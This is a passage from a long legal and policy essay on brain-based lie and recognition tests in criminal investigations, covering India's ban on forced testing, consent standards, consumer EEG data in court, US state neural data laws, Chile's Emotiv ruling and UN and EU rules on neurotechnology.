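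Balakrishnan replied that the judges in 1961 had not been thinking of such techniques. He thought the deciding fact was that an examiner gets knowledge from the person's mind that investigators could not otherwise obtain. The person's lack of control did not justify this, because the test makes people convey what they know whether they want to or not. This departs from the wording of the older ruling, but following that wording would be worse, because police could then avoid the right to silence by using a machine that takes away the choice to be silent.

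The right against self-incrimination protects people only from criminal charges and penalties. The court therefore also relied on the constitution's guarantee of personal liberty, and held that forced tests violate mental privacy and amount to cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. This protects people even when nobody intends to prosecute them. The government's polygraph manual said that victims of alleged sex offences should be available for testing, but the court ruled that no victim could be forced to take any of the tests.

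Government lawyers argued that the tests were less harsh than the beatings some police used, and that they might be needed to stop a terrorist attack. Balakrishnan called the comparison with beatings circular, because it replaces one kind of improper behaviour with another. He also doubted that the tests would help in an emergency, because they take time to prepare and interpret, and someone under sodium pentothal is as likely to give false information as useful facts. Police had in any case been using the tests regardless of how serious the offence was.

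### What the court left to volunteers

The ban covers forced testing in criminal investigations "or otherwise", but people may still volunteer for the tests. The court told police to follow the polygraph guidelines that India's National Human Rights Commission published in 2000, and to adopt similar safeguards for the other tests. A Home Ministry minister repeated this instruction to India's upper house that August (Rajya Sabha, 2010).

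Under the guidelines, the suspect must have access to a lawyer, and both the lawyer and the police must explain the physical, emotional and legal consequences. The suspect then consents before a magistrate, with the lawyer present. The magistrate must consider how long police have held the suspect and how they have questioned him. An independent agency, such as a hospital, must record the test with a lawyer present.

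Even a volunteer's results aren't admissible by themselves, because he has no conscious control over his responses. But prosecutors may use anything that police discover with the help of those results. If a man agrees to a test about six possible hiding places, responds most strongly to a well, and police find the knife there, a court can admit the knife. If he responds to none of the six, his lawyer can't rely on the result at trial. The rule makes sense as a way to keep out unreliable evidence, since the knife is evidence whether or not the test is reliable. But the test can lead to a volunteer's conviction, and the most it can do in his favor is prompt police to look for someone else.

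Some volunteers are suspects who ask for BEOS in the hope of clearing their names. The 2010 judgment describes BEAP, but its reasoning applies at least as strongly to BEOS, which is supposed to detect a person's own experience of a crime.

Courts have sometimes upheld a suspect's refusal. In 2024 a Kolkata court rejected federal investigators' request to use narcoanalysis on Sanjay Roy, who was accused of raping and murdering a doctor, because he would not consent. But in 2023, thirteen years after the ban, a High Court accepted a police plan to use narcoanalysis on all the accused in another case without requiring their consent. The Supreme Court overturned the High Court's order in *Amlesh Kumar v. State of Bihar* (2025).

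It is unclear how often police still test people without valid consent. The editor's summary at the top of ИноСМИ's translation of the New York Times article refers to the use of BEOS in interrogations without consent. That single line is weak evidence of current practice, but recorded consent doesn't prove that a suspect felt able to refuse.

### What valid consent requires

Guterres's standard has five parts:

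- **Free** consent means that nobody has threatened the person or offered a reward for agreeing. British judges applied a similar test to confessions in 1914, excluding those that came from "fear of prejudice or hope of advantage" held out by someone in authority.
- **Prior** consent comes before the test, with enough time to think and talk to a lawyer. A signature afterwards doesn't count.
- **Informed** consent requires the person to understand what the test measures, how often it is wrong, who will keep the recording and what police may do with the result.
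- **Explicit** consent is a clear yes to a particular test for a particular purpose. Sitting quietly while a technician fits the electrodes isn't enough.
- **Revocable** consent can be withdrawn, and the person must not suffer for withdrawing it.

The UN Human Rights Council has used much the same wording for all neurotechnological interventions on humans, including medical ones. Some of the conditions it sets are much harder to meet in a police station than in a hospital.

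A suspect can't give fully informed consent to BEOS, because its error rate is unknown. Recognition tests also limit informed consent, because the examiner can't tell a suspect which details are correct without spoiling the test. The examiner could show the suspect's lawyer the full list of items without marking the correct ones, but if the lawyer shared the list, a guilty suspect could prepare countermeasures.

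Consent is also difficult to revoke in time. Balakrishnan cites a Canadian case in which a police officer trained in hypnosis questioned a 17-year-old boy about his mother's murder, and the boy fell into a mild trance and confessed. One of the judges, Jean Beetz, observed that a suspect in an ordinary interview can decide whether to answer each question, but loses that choice under hypnosis or a truth drug, even if he agreed to it. Someone taking a recognition test remains fully conscious and can stop before the next item, but her brain responds to the current one in well under a second, before she can decide whether to answer.

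For the same reason, a lawyer is less useful during a brain test than during an interview. A client can follow a lawyer's advice not to answer a question, but she can't choose not to recognise a knife. Most of the protection therefore has to come before the test begins.

### When refusal looks like guilt

The most serious objection to consent in custody is that suspects can't freely agree to a test if refusing makes them look guilty. A detective may reason that an innocent person would have nothing to fear. How strong that inference is depends on who refuses:

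odds of guilt after a refusal = odds before × share of guilty suspects who refuse / share of innocent suspects who refuse

Suppose half of guilty suspects refuse and a tenth of innocent ones do. A refusal then multiplies the odds of guilt by five, so a suspect who was 50% likely to be guilty becomes 83% likely after refusing. An innocent person who understood this would feel strong pressure to agree.

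The test doesn't have to work for this to happen. If guilty people believe that a worthless test can expose them, they will avoid it, and innocent people who also refuse will come under suspicion. But if lawyers told all their clients to refuse, and 90% of both the guilty and the innocent did, a refusal would not be evidence of guilt.

Indian law forbids trial judges from holding a defendant's silence against him, and a country could apply the same rule to a refused brain test. Not every country would do so. In England and Wales, if a suspect refuses without good cause to give an intimate sample such as blood, a court may draw conclusions from the refusal. Even a strict rule wouldn't control what detectives think, and Balakrishnan acknowledged that people who refuse may face violence in custody, harassment or closer surveillance.

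Consent given in custody may still be valid despite these pressures. Courts accept some confessions, plea bargains and agreements to searches made there, and India's Supreme Court held in 1961 that custody alone doesn't show that police forced someone to speak. The state should have to prove that a suspect was free to refuse a brain test, and it should need stronger proof than for an ordinary interview because she can't choose her answers once the test has begun.

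### An innocent suspect asks for a test

Suppose police have held a woman for two days on suspicion of stabbing her business partner to death. She is innocent, knows nothing about how he died, and asks for a recognition test. If consent in custody can never be free, the state has to refuse, supposedly to protect her from pressure. She could fairly reply that the pressure comes from the accusation, which the test may help her escape.

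Her request doesn't prove that she is choosing freely, though. She may be desperate after two nights in a cell, or she may think the test is more accurate than it is. Detectives may also have told her about the knife, in which case she could fail even if she is innocent. Before advising her, a good lawyer would want to know exactly what the police had said to her.

A **total ban** on brain tests for suspects would protect people who don't want one, because nobody could blame them for refusing. It would also deprive this woman of evidence that might help her. If the test is BEOS, she would lose very little, because nobody knows how much weight a pass deserves. But if police have kept the details of the stabbing secret and she could take a well-designed P300 test, a pass might be a good reason to look for another suspect. A ban would therefore do more harm to suspects like her as tests improved.

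One option is to let the suspect take the test after a lawyer and a judge have both checked that she understands it and that nobody has threatened her. This is close to the Indian system, except that a court could also admit the result if the test were reliable. Some of the harm would fall on later suspects who don't want a test, because refusing would look worse. A judge can ask whether an officer threatened a suspect but can't easily remove her belief that refusing would count against her. If she fails the test, the result may also convince police that she did it.

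The protection also depends on the quality of the lawyer. A lawyer who meets the client ten minutes before the hearing may know no more about EEG than the client does. Andrew says people in pre-trial detention may need special protection, and warns that the cost of neurotechnology could give richer defendants better access to evidence in their favour.

**Admission only for the defence** would let the woman use a pass but prevent prosecutors from using a failure, so she would have much less to lose. There is a reasonable argument for treating the two sides differently, because the right against self-incrimination belongs to the accused and prosecutors have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

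American courts have been wary of such evidence even when the defence offers it. In 1926 Missouri judges refused to consider a doctor's evidence that a man accused of rape had denied the crime under a truth serum, complaining that nobody had told them "from what well this serum is drawn". The US Supreme Court ruled in *Rock v. Arkansas* (1987) that a state could not automatically exclude a defendant's testimony because hypnosis had refreshed her memory. But in *United States v. Scheffer* (1998) it upheld a ban on polygraph evidence in military trials, even for the defence. The cases differ partly because Rock wanted to give her own account of events, while Scheffer wanted to support his with polygraph results.

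The main drawback of a rule that favours the defence is that guilty people can keep taking the test until they pass. Suppose there are 100 suspects, 80 of them guilty, and a test that classifies 90% of each group correctly. If everyone takes it once, 8 guilty people and 18 innocent people pass, so 31% of those who pass are guilty. If everyone may try up to three times and hide the failures, and the attempts are independent, about 22 guilty people and all 20 innocent people pass. More than half of those who pass are then guilty, so a pass is almost useless to an innocent suspect.

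The test can also harm co-defendants. If only two people could have committed the stabbing, evidence that clears one of them incriminates the other, who never agreed to a test. And if most innocent defendants submitted a passing result, judges and juries might grow suspicious of those who didn't, so some of the pressure to take the test would return.

If independent scientists have validated a test, the best rule is probably to require a judge's approval and admit the results only as defence evidence. Only the suspect's lawyer could request a test, and police could not propose one. An independent laboratory would register the first attempt, and only a pass on that attempt could go to court. Police would not learn about a failure, and prosecutors could not comment on the absence of a result. A judge could still exclude a pass that would unfairly damage a co-defendant.

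This would be stricter than Guterres's consent rule, which, as Inside BCI reports it, doesn't distinguish between the prosecution and the defence. It would still let some guilty people benefit from a false pass. Until a test has been through independent review, courts should exclude its results for both sides.

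## Neural data from consumer devices

Companies sell EEG headbands, earbuds and headsets for meditation, sleep, concentration and gaming. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, analysed 271 neurotechnology companies and found that the market has been shifting towards consumer products since 2018. A suspect who refuses brain tests may already have recorded her brain activity at home with one of these devices. According to Global Issues, Guterres warned that such recordings could end up in legal proceedings without courts recognising how sensitive they are.

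### From a headband to a courtroom

Suppose a woman puts on a headband at 9 pm and starts a guided meditation. At 9.40 pm somebody attacks her neighbour, and the police suspect the woman.

A simple headband might have four electrodes, each taking 256 readings a second. At two bytes a reading, this is about 7 megabytes an hour, so the company can afford to keep every session for decades. Genser, Damianos and Yuste (2024), in *Safeguarding Brain Data*, write that consumer companies collect gigabytes to terabytes, which seems far too high for one session with a device like this. They also estimate that a company may upload a hundred times more data than its device needs. Someone could later analyse that excess for another purpose.

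Consumer EEG devices can have other sensors besides electrodes. The makers of the Muse headband, for example, also collect heartbeat and movement data. The app records when the session began and which account was used, and software turns the EEG into a score for something like calm or attention.

The movement data may well be the most useful part in court. If they show the wearer sitting still until ten, they support the woman's alibi, provided she can show that she was wearing the headband. If the recording stops at 9.20, the prosecutor will ask why.

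The EEG could help with a few narrow questions, such as whether she was asleep. It couldn't show whether she recognised the weapon, because a P300 can only be interpreted if the examiner knows what the person saw and exactly when. A gaming headset comes closer to meeting those conditions, since the game controls what appears on the screen and can log the time. In 2012 Ivan Martinovic and colleagues showed volunteers pictures of things such as bank cards while they wore a cheap gaming headset. The EEG revealed some private information, such as which bank a volunteer used, and reduced the researchers' uncertainty by roughly 15% to 40% compared with random guessing. These results are much too weak to prove anything about one person, but a game could collect such responses without the player noticing.

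The calm score would be the worst evidence. The woman may have scored badly at ten o'clock because she heard shouting next door, but a prosecutor might argue that the score shows guilt.

There seems to be no well-known criminal case involving EEG from a consumer headset. Global Issues says such evidence could be used "one day" but gives no example.

### Pacemakers and fitness trackers

The nearest precedents come from devices that monitor the heart or count steps. In 2016 Ross Compton told police in Ohio that he had packed several bags, broken a window and thrown the bags out before escaping a fire at his house. Police got a warrant for the data in his pacemaker. A cardiologist thought it highly improbable that a man with his heart condition had done all this in the time available, and prosecutors charged Compton with arson. A judge ruled in 2017 that they could use the data, but Compton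 died before his trial.

Richard Dabate told police that an intruder had shot his wife, Connie, at their home in Connecticut in 2015. Her Fitbit recorded her moving for about an hour after the time he gave for the shooting. A jury convicted him of her murder in 2022.

Data from a fitness tracker can also clear a suspect. After Nicole VanderHeyden's murder in Wisconsin in 2016, police first suspected her boyfriend, but his Fitbit had counted only about a dozen steps around the time of the killing. Prosecutors used the step count at the trial of another man, George Burch. The judge admitted it but kept out the device's sleep data, and the jury convicted Burch. He appealed, partly because no expert had explained the Fitbit to the jury. In *State v. Burch* (2021), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a step counter isn't complicated enough to require expert testimony.

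These cases involve inferences of very different lengths. Anyone can infer that a woman who is walking around is alive. A doctor had to infer from Compton's heart rhythm what he could physically do. An attention score would require an expert to infer a mental state from voltages on the scalp, and then an argument connecting that mental state to something that matters in the case. Courts used to fitness trackers could easily miss the difference, because a headband's app may show steps and attention side by side as numbers.

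### Who can get the recording

The right against self-incrimination probably wouldn't help the woman with the headband. She made the recording voluntarily, before anyone suspected her, so it resembles a document that police seize with a warrant. In the United States, police can also get many business records with a subpoena, which is easier to obtain than a warrant. The US Supreme Court required a warrant for a long record of someone's phone locations in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), partly because such records reveal so much about a person's life. A defence lawyer could make the same argument about months of EEG recordings, but the courts have not settled the question.

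Much therefore depends on what the company has kept and what it has promised. Genser and colleagues, writing for the Neurorights Foundation, tried to find out by reading the privacy policies, terms and licences of 30 companies. They found the companies by searching online for non-medical products that record neural data and that anyone can buy. From August 2023 they wrote to each company up to three times, and eleven replied. Two researchers coded every document separately and consulted a third when they disagreed.

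| What the companies' documents state | Companies out of 30 |
|---|---|
| The company collects neural data | 13 |
| It may share personal information with third parties | 20 |
| It may hand over data to comply with legal requests | 17 |
| It does not sell data | 4 |
| Customers can withdraw consent | 16 |
| Customers can delete their data | 14 |
| It encrypts data | 6 |

None of the 30 companies promised to resist requests from police or governments, whereas the genetic testing company 23andMe said it would use all practical legal means to do so. Some companies also require little before they hand over data. OpenBCI lists a "governmental request" among its reasons for disclosure, which could mean little more than a letter, while Healium's policy requires a court order, a subpoena or other legal compulsion.

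The foundation's headline figures are less reliable than the counts in the table. It reports that 29 of the 30 companies "can and may" pass data to third parties, but nine of those had unclear policies, and eight of the nine had published only a website policy. It also reports that 29 companies have access to customers' neural data without meaningful limits. The exception is g.tec, whose Unicorn headset sends recordings only to the customer's own computer. But according to the review, FocusCalm keeps EEG data on the customer's phone and deletes them after each use, which is surely a meaningful limit.

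The review covers what companies wrote, not what they did, and describes the market before any American state law on neural data was in force. The foundation also campaigns for stricter rules. The review's most useful finding is probably that companies disagree about whether EEG data are personal information. Emotiv, which makes EEG headsets, told customers that they are not, because they can't identify anyone by themselves, while Healium told customers the opposite. If a company doesn't count EEG data as personal information, its promise to protect personal information may not cover the recordings. Emotiv, for example, deleted most personal information when a customer closed an account but kept EEG data, without the customer's name, for research and to improve its services.

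Recordings can also end up with people or companies the customer didn't expect. Twelve companies said they might transfer data in a merger or sale. After going bankrupt in 2025, 23andMe sold assets that included its customers' genetic data. In China, an investor in BrainCo, which makes FocusCalm, gave 50 of the company's headbands to a primary school to monitor pupils' concentration. The full data went to the company's server and the teacher but not to the parents. The school suspended the programme after a Wall Street Journal video about it drew wide attention.

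Employers may hold recordings too. Lost Coast Outpost's *Would You Trust Your Boss With Data About Your Brain?* (2026) reports that trucking and mining firms use headbands to check that workers are alert, and that a Chinese power company has reportedly sent employees home because of warnings from sensors in their hats.

### Five state laws and a federal bill

UN News (2025) reported that manufacturers could sell or pass on the data from headbands, watches and ear pods "without restriction". This was already wrong in the European Union, which has a general data protection law, and in several American states, but it was close to the truth in much of the United States. Antonopoulos notes in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the country has no comprehensive federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices, but only case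 by case.

Five states have added neural data to existing or new privacy laws, and their definitions differ considerably. Two distinctions matter most. The central nervous system is the brain and spinal cord, while the peripheral nervous system is the network of nerves that connects them to the rest of the body. Some laws also exclude information that a company infers from something other than nerve activity. Victory (2025), in *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem*, compares the first four laws:

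- **Colorado** (in force since August 2024) includes both parts of the nervous system, but protects neural data only if a company uses them, or intends to use them, to identify someone.
- **California** (January 2025) also includes both parts, but excludes data "inferred from nonneural information". The stricter rules for sensitive data apply only when a company uses the data to infer something about a person.
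- **Montana** (October 2025) includes both parts but excludes "downstream physical effects" such as pupil dilation, breathing rate and motor activity. Legislators added neural data to a law on genetic privacy, whose duties apply only to organisations that sell genetic tests or handle genetic data.
- **Connecticut** (July 2026) includes any information that comes from measuring the central nervous system.

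The fifth law, Vermont's S.71, uses the same definition as Connecticut's but doesn't take effect until January 2028. Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026) explains that it will apply to any company that handles sensitive data from at least 3,000 consumers, regardless of revenue. The company will need consent, and even then it may use the data only as reasonably necessary for the purpose for which it collected them. A meditation company therefore couldn't collect EEG to guide a session and then use it for unrelated advertising. It might try to avoid this limit by listing advertising as a purpose from the start, but Cooley advises companies considering this to consult experienced lawyers.

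In September 2025, Senators Schumer, Cantwell and Markey introduced the *Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act of 2025* (MIND Act) in the U.S. Congress. The bill would direct the FTC to study how neural data should be governed, but would not itself protect any recording. Alston & Bird's *Unlocking the MIND Act* explains that the bill's definition of neural data covers both the central and peripheral nervous systems and isn't limited to a particular use such as identification.

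Three kinds of data show the differences most clearly. The first is the raw EEG trace from the woman's headband, and the second is an attention score that software calculates from that trace. The third comes from a wristband that lets her control a computer with small hand movements. The wristband detects the voltages produced when nerves make her forearm muscles contract.

| Law | Raw EEG trace | Attention score from EEG | Wristband's muscle signal |
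|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Only for identification | Only for identification | Probably, but only for identification |
| California | Yes | Probably | Arguable |
| Montana | Only if the company handles genetic data | Probably, on the same condition | Probably not |
| Connecticut | Yes | Probably | No |
| Vermont (from 2028) | Yes | Probably | No |
| MIND Act (study only) | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly |

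The attention score probably counts as neural data under the California and Connecticut laws. California excludes only inferences from *nonneural* information, which suggests that it includes inferences from neural information, and Connecticut's phrase "any information" is broad. A company could argue that the software generated the score, not the measurement, but this argument seems weak.

The muscle signal is harder to classify because nerves cause the electrical activity but muscles produce it. In California, a lawyer could call it a measurement of either the peripheral nervous system or muscle. Montana excludes "motor activity", which makes the second reading more likely there. In Colorado, the answer could change if the wristband also unlocked a phone by recognising its owner's signals, because the signals would then be used for identification.

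Colorado's and Montana's laws on neural data may be much weaker than they sound. Victory doubts that Colorado's law covers many consumer recordings, because companies don't normally use neural data to identify people. A headband company with no genetic data could reasonably argue that Montana's law applies only to organisations that deal in genetics, though legislators may not have intended that limit.

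None of these laws would keep the woman's recording out of court. They regulate companies, and American consumer privacy laws generally let a company comply with a subpoena or warrant. They help mainly before police request the data, because police can't seize a recording that a company never collected or has already deleted. But deletion could also hurt the woman, since the recording might have supported her alibi.

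Legislators continue to propose stricter rules. By August 2026 the California Assembly had passed two bills. One would bar employers from collecting brain data except for safety, and the other would ban the sale of sensitive personal information, including neural data. Both were well advanced in the state Senate.

Vermont's second law shows how little a declaration of rights may achieve. Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) recognises rights to mental privacy, freedom of thought and protection from unauthorised manipulation of the brain. Cooley reports that legislators removed the enforceable privacy rules before passing it. As passed, the law mainly requires an advisory council to recommend further protections by January 2027. One of the listed rights, read literally, lets people change "an individual's decision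 regarding neurotechnology", though legislators presumably meant that people could change their own decisions.

### Chile and the Emotiv ruling

Chile went further and amended its constitution in 2021. Both chambers of Congress approved the amendment unanimously. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Who's Reading Your Mind?*, it requires the law to "especially protect brain activity, as well as the information from it".

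Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed the amendment, then bought an Emotiv headset, used it and sued the company. He objected that Emotiv stored his recordings on its servers and could keep using them for research. Emotiv replied that he had accepted its terms and that it removed identifying details before using recordings for research. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ruled for Girardi and ordered Emotiv to delete his data. It also told the health and customs authorities to examine the device.

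The court didn't accept a general agreement to the company's terms as consent to research, even though Girardi's name had been removed from the data. The ruling directly challenges a practice that Genser and colleagues found at several companies, which keep EEG data indefinitely after removing names.

The ruling is a narrower precedent than campaigners sometimes suggest. The court ordered Emotiv to delete only Girardi's data, and he was not a typical customer. Genser and colleagues write that Emotiv violated a new right to mental privacy, but the amendment doesn't use that term. The court also relied on the older constitutional right to privacy and on the rules about consent to research, so it might have ruled the same way on data from a heart monitor. The case didn't involve police, so it doesn't show how a Chilean judge would treat a prosecutor's request for the same recording.

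### Is neural data "uniquely sensitive"?

Neural data may reveal health conditions, emotions, personality traits, willingness to take risks and memories of particular stimuli, according to Law360's *Comparing New Neural Data Privacy Laws In 4 States* (2025). This is one reason to accept Guterres's description of the data as uniquely sensitive. JURIST's *Lack of international model law for neurotechnology and neurodata raises privacy concerns* (2025) quotes the UN's independent expert on privacy, who says the data relate directly to a person's cognitive state and reflect unique experiences and emotions.

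Supporters of neurorights also stress that people can't control their brain signals. Someone who wears a headband to improve her concentration can't limit the EEG recording to signals about her attention. Genser and colleagues point out that she may even disclose things she doesn't know herself. EEG can show signs of epilepsy, for example. If she later crashes her car, a prosecutor might use the recording to argue that she should have known she was unfit to drive, while her lawyer might use it to argue that a seizure caused the crash, not carelessness.

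These are good reasons to call neural data highly sensitive, but it is harder to defend calling data from consumer headsets uniquely sensitive. Detectives investigating the attack on the neighbour would learn far more from the woman's phone than from her headset. The phone might contain angry messages, a search for the neighbour's address and a record of where she was at 9.40. Victory notes that browsing history can also give clues to what someone thinks or feels, and that a combination of heart rate, breathing, sweating and speech may reveal more about emotions than a direct measurement of the nervous system.

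People have as little control over their DNA as over their neural data, and DNA also identifies relatives who never agreed to a test. DNA databases have already led police to a murderer. Genser and colleagues call it "indisputable" that consumer neural data will soon identify people too, but they acknowledge that they know of no current EEG-based system that has been used to do so.

The claim is much more plausible for speech implants, because no phone can pick up inner speech. But the report's definition of neural data also includes a recording of somebody meditating in a four-electrode headband, and the claim doesn't necessarily hold for that.

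Calling all neural data unique could also mislead jurors. A juror told that a recording is more sensitive than any other kind of data may conclude that it must reveal what the defendant was thinking, which is the mistake Guterres warns against. Victory similarly criticizes "neurohype", the exaggeration of what these devices can do.

### Regulating inferences instead

A company could sell two versions of an attention monitor for students, one that calculates a score from EEG and one that uses a camera to track the eyes. Both could give a teacher the same score, with the same consequences for the student. Connecticut's neural data law probably covers only the EEG version. California's and Montana's laws specifically exclude the kind of information the camera version produces.

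An alternative is to regulate inferences about the mind, whatever data they come from, which would remove the incentive to replace electrodes with a camera just to avoid the law. The MIND Act is a step toward this approach. According to Inside Privacy, the FTC's study under the act would also include "other related data", such as eye movements, voice, facial expressions and heart rate, if someone could use them to infer a cognitive, emotional or psychological state.

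The Neurorights Foundation advises states against this broader approach. Its *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* (2026) gives two reasons: data from other sensors are much less sensitive, and companies with an interest in each kind of data would oppose the rules. It adds that all four states with laws at that point had considered the broader approach and rejected it. The American Medical Association also opposes adding such inferences to the definition of neural data, because it considers them a separate category with its own regulatory needs.

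The political argument is persuasive. California's legislators passed their neural data law with no votes against it, which they probably wouldn't have done if every maker of smartwatches and cameras had lobbied against it. The argument about sensitivity is weaker, because someone can lose a job over a correct inference that she is depressed, whether it came from her brain activity or her typing. The medical association's position is compatible with regulating both kinds of data, as long as legislators don't call both neural data.

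A broad rule about inferring mental states would cover almost every online business, because even a shop that recommends running shoes is guessing what its customers want. Legislators could avoid this by naming the inferences that worry them, such as those about emotions, mental illness or truthfulness, or the decisions in which those inferences matter most, such as hiring, insurance and criminal justice.

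Such a rule also doesn't cover recordings that nobody has analysed yet. A company could store ten years of EEG recordings without inferring anything from them, then sell them when better software arrived. Limits on collecting and keeping raw recordings are therefore still necessary. It makes sense for these limits to single out neural data, along with DNA and other data likely to reveal much more in future than it does now.

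In court, the accuracy of an inference should matter more than its source. If a prosecutor says that the woman was agitated at ten o'clock, the judge should ask for the same evidence of accuracy whether the claim is based on her headband, her watch or the sound of her voice. If only neural data required such evidence, the prosecutor could avoid providing it by using data from the watch instead.

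## International rules on neurotechnology and their legal force

Nearly everything that international bodies have written about neurotechnology is **soft law**, meaning that it guides states without binding them. Nobody can take a government to court for ignoring Guterres's recommendations, whereas Connecticut's attorney general can sue a company for breaking the state's rules on neural data. The Covenant is a treaty and binds the states that have ratified it, but it dates from 1966 and doesn't mention brain recordings.

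A government that forces a suspect to take a brain test therefore breaks no UN rule specific to neurotechnology, but it may well break the Covenant. The newer texts matter partly because they help judges and officials work out what the Covenant requires.

### How soft law gains force

A recommendation can spread when another UN body repeats it, but repeating it does not always mean endorsing it. In its April 2025 resolution 58/6, *Neurotechnology and Human Rights*, the Human Rights Council noted Guterres's 2024 remark that the potential use of neurotechnology in criminal justice "also raises concerns". In UN drafting, "noting" something expresses neither approval nor disapproval. The Council shows support by "welcoming" a document, as it did in the same resolution with a study by its own advisers.

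Soft law can also influence how experts interpret a treaty. In 1955 a UN congress on crime adopted non-binding minimum rules for the treatment of prisoners. In *Mukong v. Cameroon* (1994), the Human Rights Committee used those rules to decide what the Covenant's guarantee of humane detention requires, including enough floor space and a separate bed. If a prisoner complained about a forced brain test, the Committee could use Guterres's consent standard in the same way.

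National legislatures sometimes turn soft law into statutes. The OECD published privacy guidelines in 1980, and the preamble to Australia's Privacy Act 1988 gives them as one reason for the law. Governments can also write a treaty on the same subject. The General Assembly adopted a declaration against torture in 1975 and a binding convention in 1984.

Courts cite soft law too. When India's Supreme Court banned compulsory brain tests in 2010, Chief Justice Balakrishnan cited principles on detention that the General Assembly adopted in 1988. One of them forbids interrogation methods that impair a detainee's capacity to make decisions. The principles didn't bind the court, which relied mainly on India's constitution, but they supported its conclusion that forced tests are degrading.

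Governments can also apply soft law through procurement. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights ask states to promote respect for human rights among the companies they buy from. Norway's procurement law requires public bodies to have routines for promoting this respect when a purchase carries a risk of abuses. No well-known purchasing rule seems to cover neurotechnology, but one could be very effective. For example, a police force that refused to buy any brain test without credible published error rates would rule out BEOS without a new law.

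Precise rules are the easiest to use in these ways. A judge can check whether a prisoner has a bed, or whether a suspect had an independent lawyer before a brain test. Guterres's proposed ban on "social control" would be much harder to apply.

### The Human Rights Council's texts

The Human Rights Council first dealt with neurotechnology in October 2022, when it adopted resolution 51/3, *Neurotechnology and Human Rights*, without a vote. The resolution's main effect was to order a study from the Council's Advisory Committee, which has 18 independent experts. It contains nothing about police, courts or prisons.

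That study, the UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee's *Impact, opportunities and challenges of neurotechnology* (2024), is in some ways stricter about criminal justice than Guterres was two years later. The Committee found it difficult to see how investigators could use the proposed techniques without violating due process. It called subjecting prisoners to "brain-reading" techniques "clearly a form of prohibited pressure". It wrote that the Covenant protects offenders against "neurocorrectives", brain interventions intended to reform them. It considered these interventions degrading "in all circumstances". It also asked states to consider international agreements to suspend or prohibit technologies with a risk of misuse, including in law enforcement.

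Some of this is too sweeping. The only source the Committee cites for its view of neurocorrectives is an article about *coercive* ones. By omitting that word, the Committee also condemns treating a prisoner who asks for brain stimulation. The proposed suspension also has no clear limit, because almost any technology carries some risk of misuse. The Australian Human Rights Commission avoided this problem by tying its own moratorium to a specific inquiry.

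The Committee was also inconsistent about what the technology can do. It wrote that neurotechnologies generally make it possible to access people's thoughts without their consent, but two paragraphs later it wrote that mind-reading was not yet achievable.

It had a stronger legal basis on evidence. Courts must exclude anything that officials obtained through torture or ill-treatment, even during an emergency, and the state must prove that an accused person made a statement freely. Guterres's demand for the highest standard of proof of consent naturally extends that rule to brain tests.

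Ana Brian Nougrères (2025), the UN's independent expert on privacy, concentrated on data. Her *Foundations and principles for the regulation of neurotechnologies* set out principles for a model law that each country could adapt. She mentioned custody only once in these principles, writing that people deprived of liberty, like children and other protected groups, need specific protection when someone collects their neural data. She didn't specify what that protection should be.

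Two of Brian Nougrères's other ideas could affect police more. She would let people revoke their consent at any time, unless their data had been irreversibly anonymized. A police laboratory might remove a suspect's name from his recording and use this exception to keep it for training software. But she also cites a network of data protection authorities that believes the brain identifies a person as unmistakably as a fingerprint does. If the network is right, it may be impossible to irreversibly anonymize a detailed scan.

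The other idea comes from her earlier proposal to update the UN's 1990 guidelines on computerised personal data. She suggested limiting the processing of neural data to health care and research aimed at relieving suffering or improving health. This would rule out most gaming headsets and any use by police or courts, even when a defendant wanted to use the evidence.

The Council did not adopt the strictest of these proposals. In resolution 58/6, also adopted without a vote, it named the right to a fair trial among the rights neurotechnology could affect but did not repeat the call for a moratorium. It asked the Advisory Committee to draft guidelines for applying the existing human rights framework to neurotechnology, an approach that largely avoids the dispute over neurorights.

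The Committee had asked for similar work, focused on freedom of thought and due in autumn 2025. The Council left out that focus and set the deadline for its 64th session, which should be in early 2027. The guidelines are probably the best opportunity for a precise UN text on brain tests in custody.

### UNESCO, INTERPOL and the European Group on Ethics

On 5 November 2025 in Samarkand, Uzbekistan, UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. Lennon's *Mind over machine* describes it as non-binding guidance that can form the basis of national policies. The Recommendation advises states to set up legal and ethical frameworks, protect personal data and assess the effects of neurotechnology on human rights. Lennon's account mentions no rule specifically for police or courts, so a justice ministry would probably find Guterres's report more useful.

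A UNESCO Recommendation carries a small obligation that a Secretary-General's recommendation lacks. UNESCO's constitution requires member states to submit the Recommendation to the relevant national authorities within a year, though they don't have to adopt any of it. The United States announced in 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026. It accounts for nearly half of the world's neurotechnology patent applications, according to the UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee.

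The text most likely to reach police officers is the technology assessment by INTERPOL and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime. Its working title addresses it to law enforcement officials and criminal justice practitioners. The call for submissions closed on 10 November 2025. According to INTERPOL, the two organisations planned to present the final version in April 2026 at a UN crime congress in Abu Dhabi, part of the series that produced the prisoner rules in 1955.

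The assessment could influence policing more than any resolution, because a police chief considering a brain test is more likely to consult INTERPOL than a General Assembly document. It would need to state error rates plainly. If it described recognition tests as promising without reporting how often innocent people who know about a crime fail them, some police forces might treat it as an endorsement.

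The European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission, argued in September 2026 that policymakers need to look beyond data protection to the whole "infrastructure" of devices, AI models, cloud services and business practices. It made this argument in the Ethics Advice Mechanism statement *Governing neuro-AI*.

The argument also applies to policing. If a company trains a lie-detection model on thousands of customers' EEG recordings and then deletes the recordings, the police can still buy the model and use it on a suspect who was never a customer. A law that protects only recordings would do little for that suspect. The group concedes that many of the capabilities it discusses are unevenly developed, and it wants rules proportionate to both present capabilities and plausible future ones.

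### What the EU AI Act bans

The EU also has binding rules. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, bans some uses of AI, and these bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Two of them could cover brain recordings.

The EU AI Act bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition in terms of biometric data, which include physiological characteristics, so the ban should cover EEG data. But it doesn't extend to police stations or prisons in general. A prison couldn't use an EEG headband to check whether a guard was angry on duty, and it probably couldn't use one on a prisoner in the prison school, but the ban wouldn't stop officers from using one on a prisoner in his cell.

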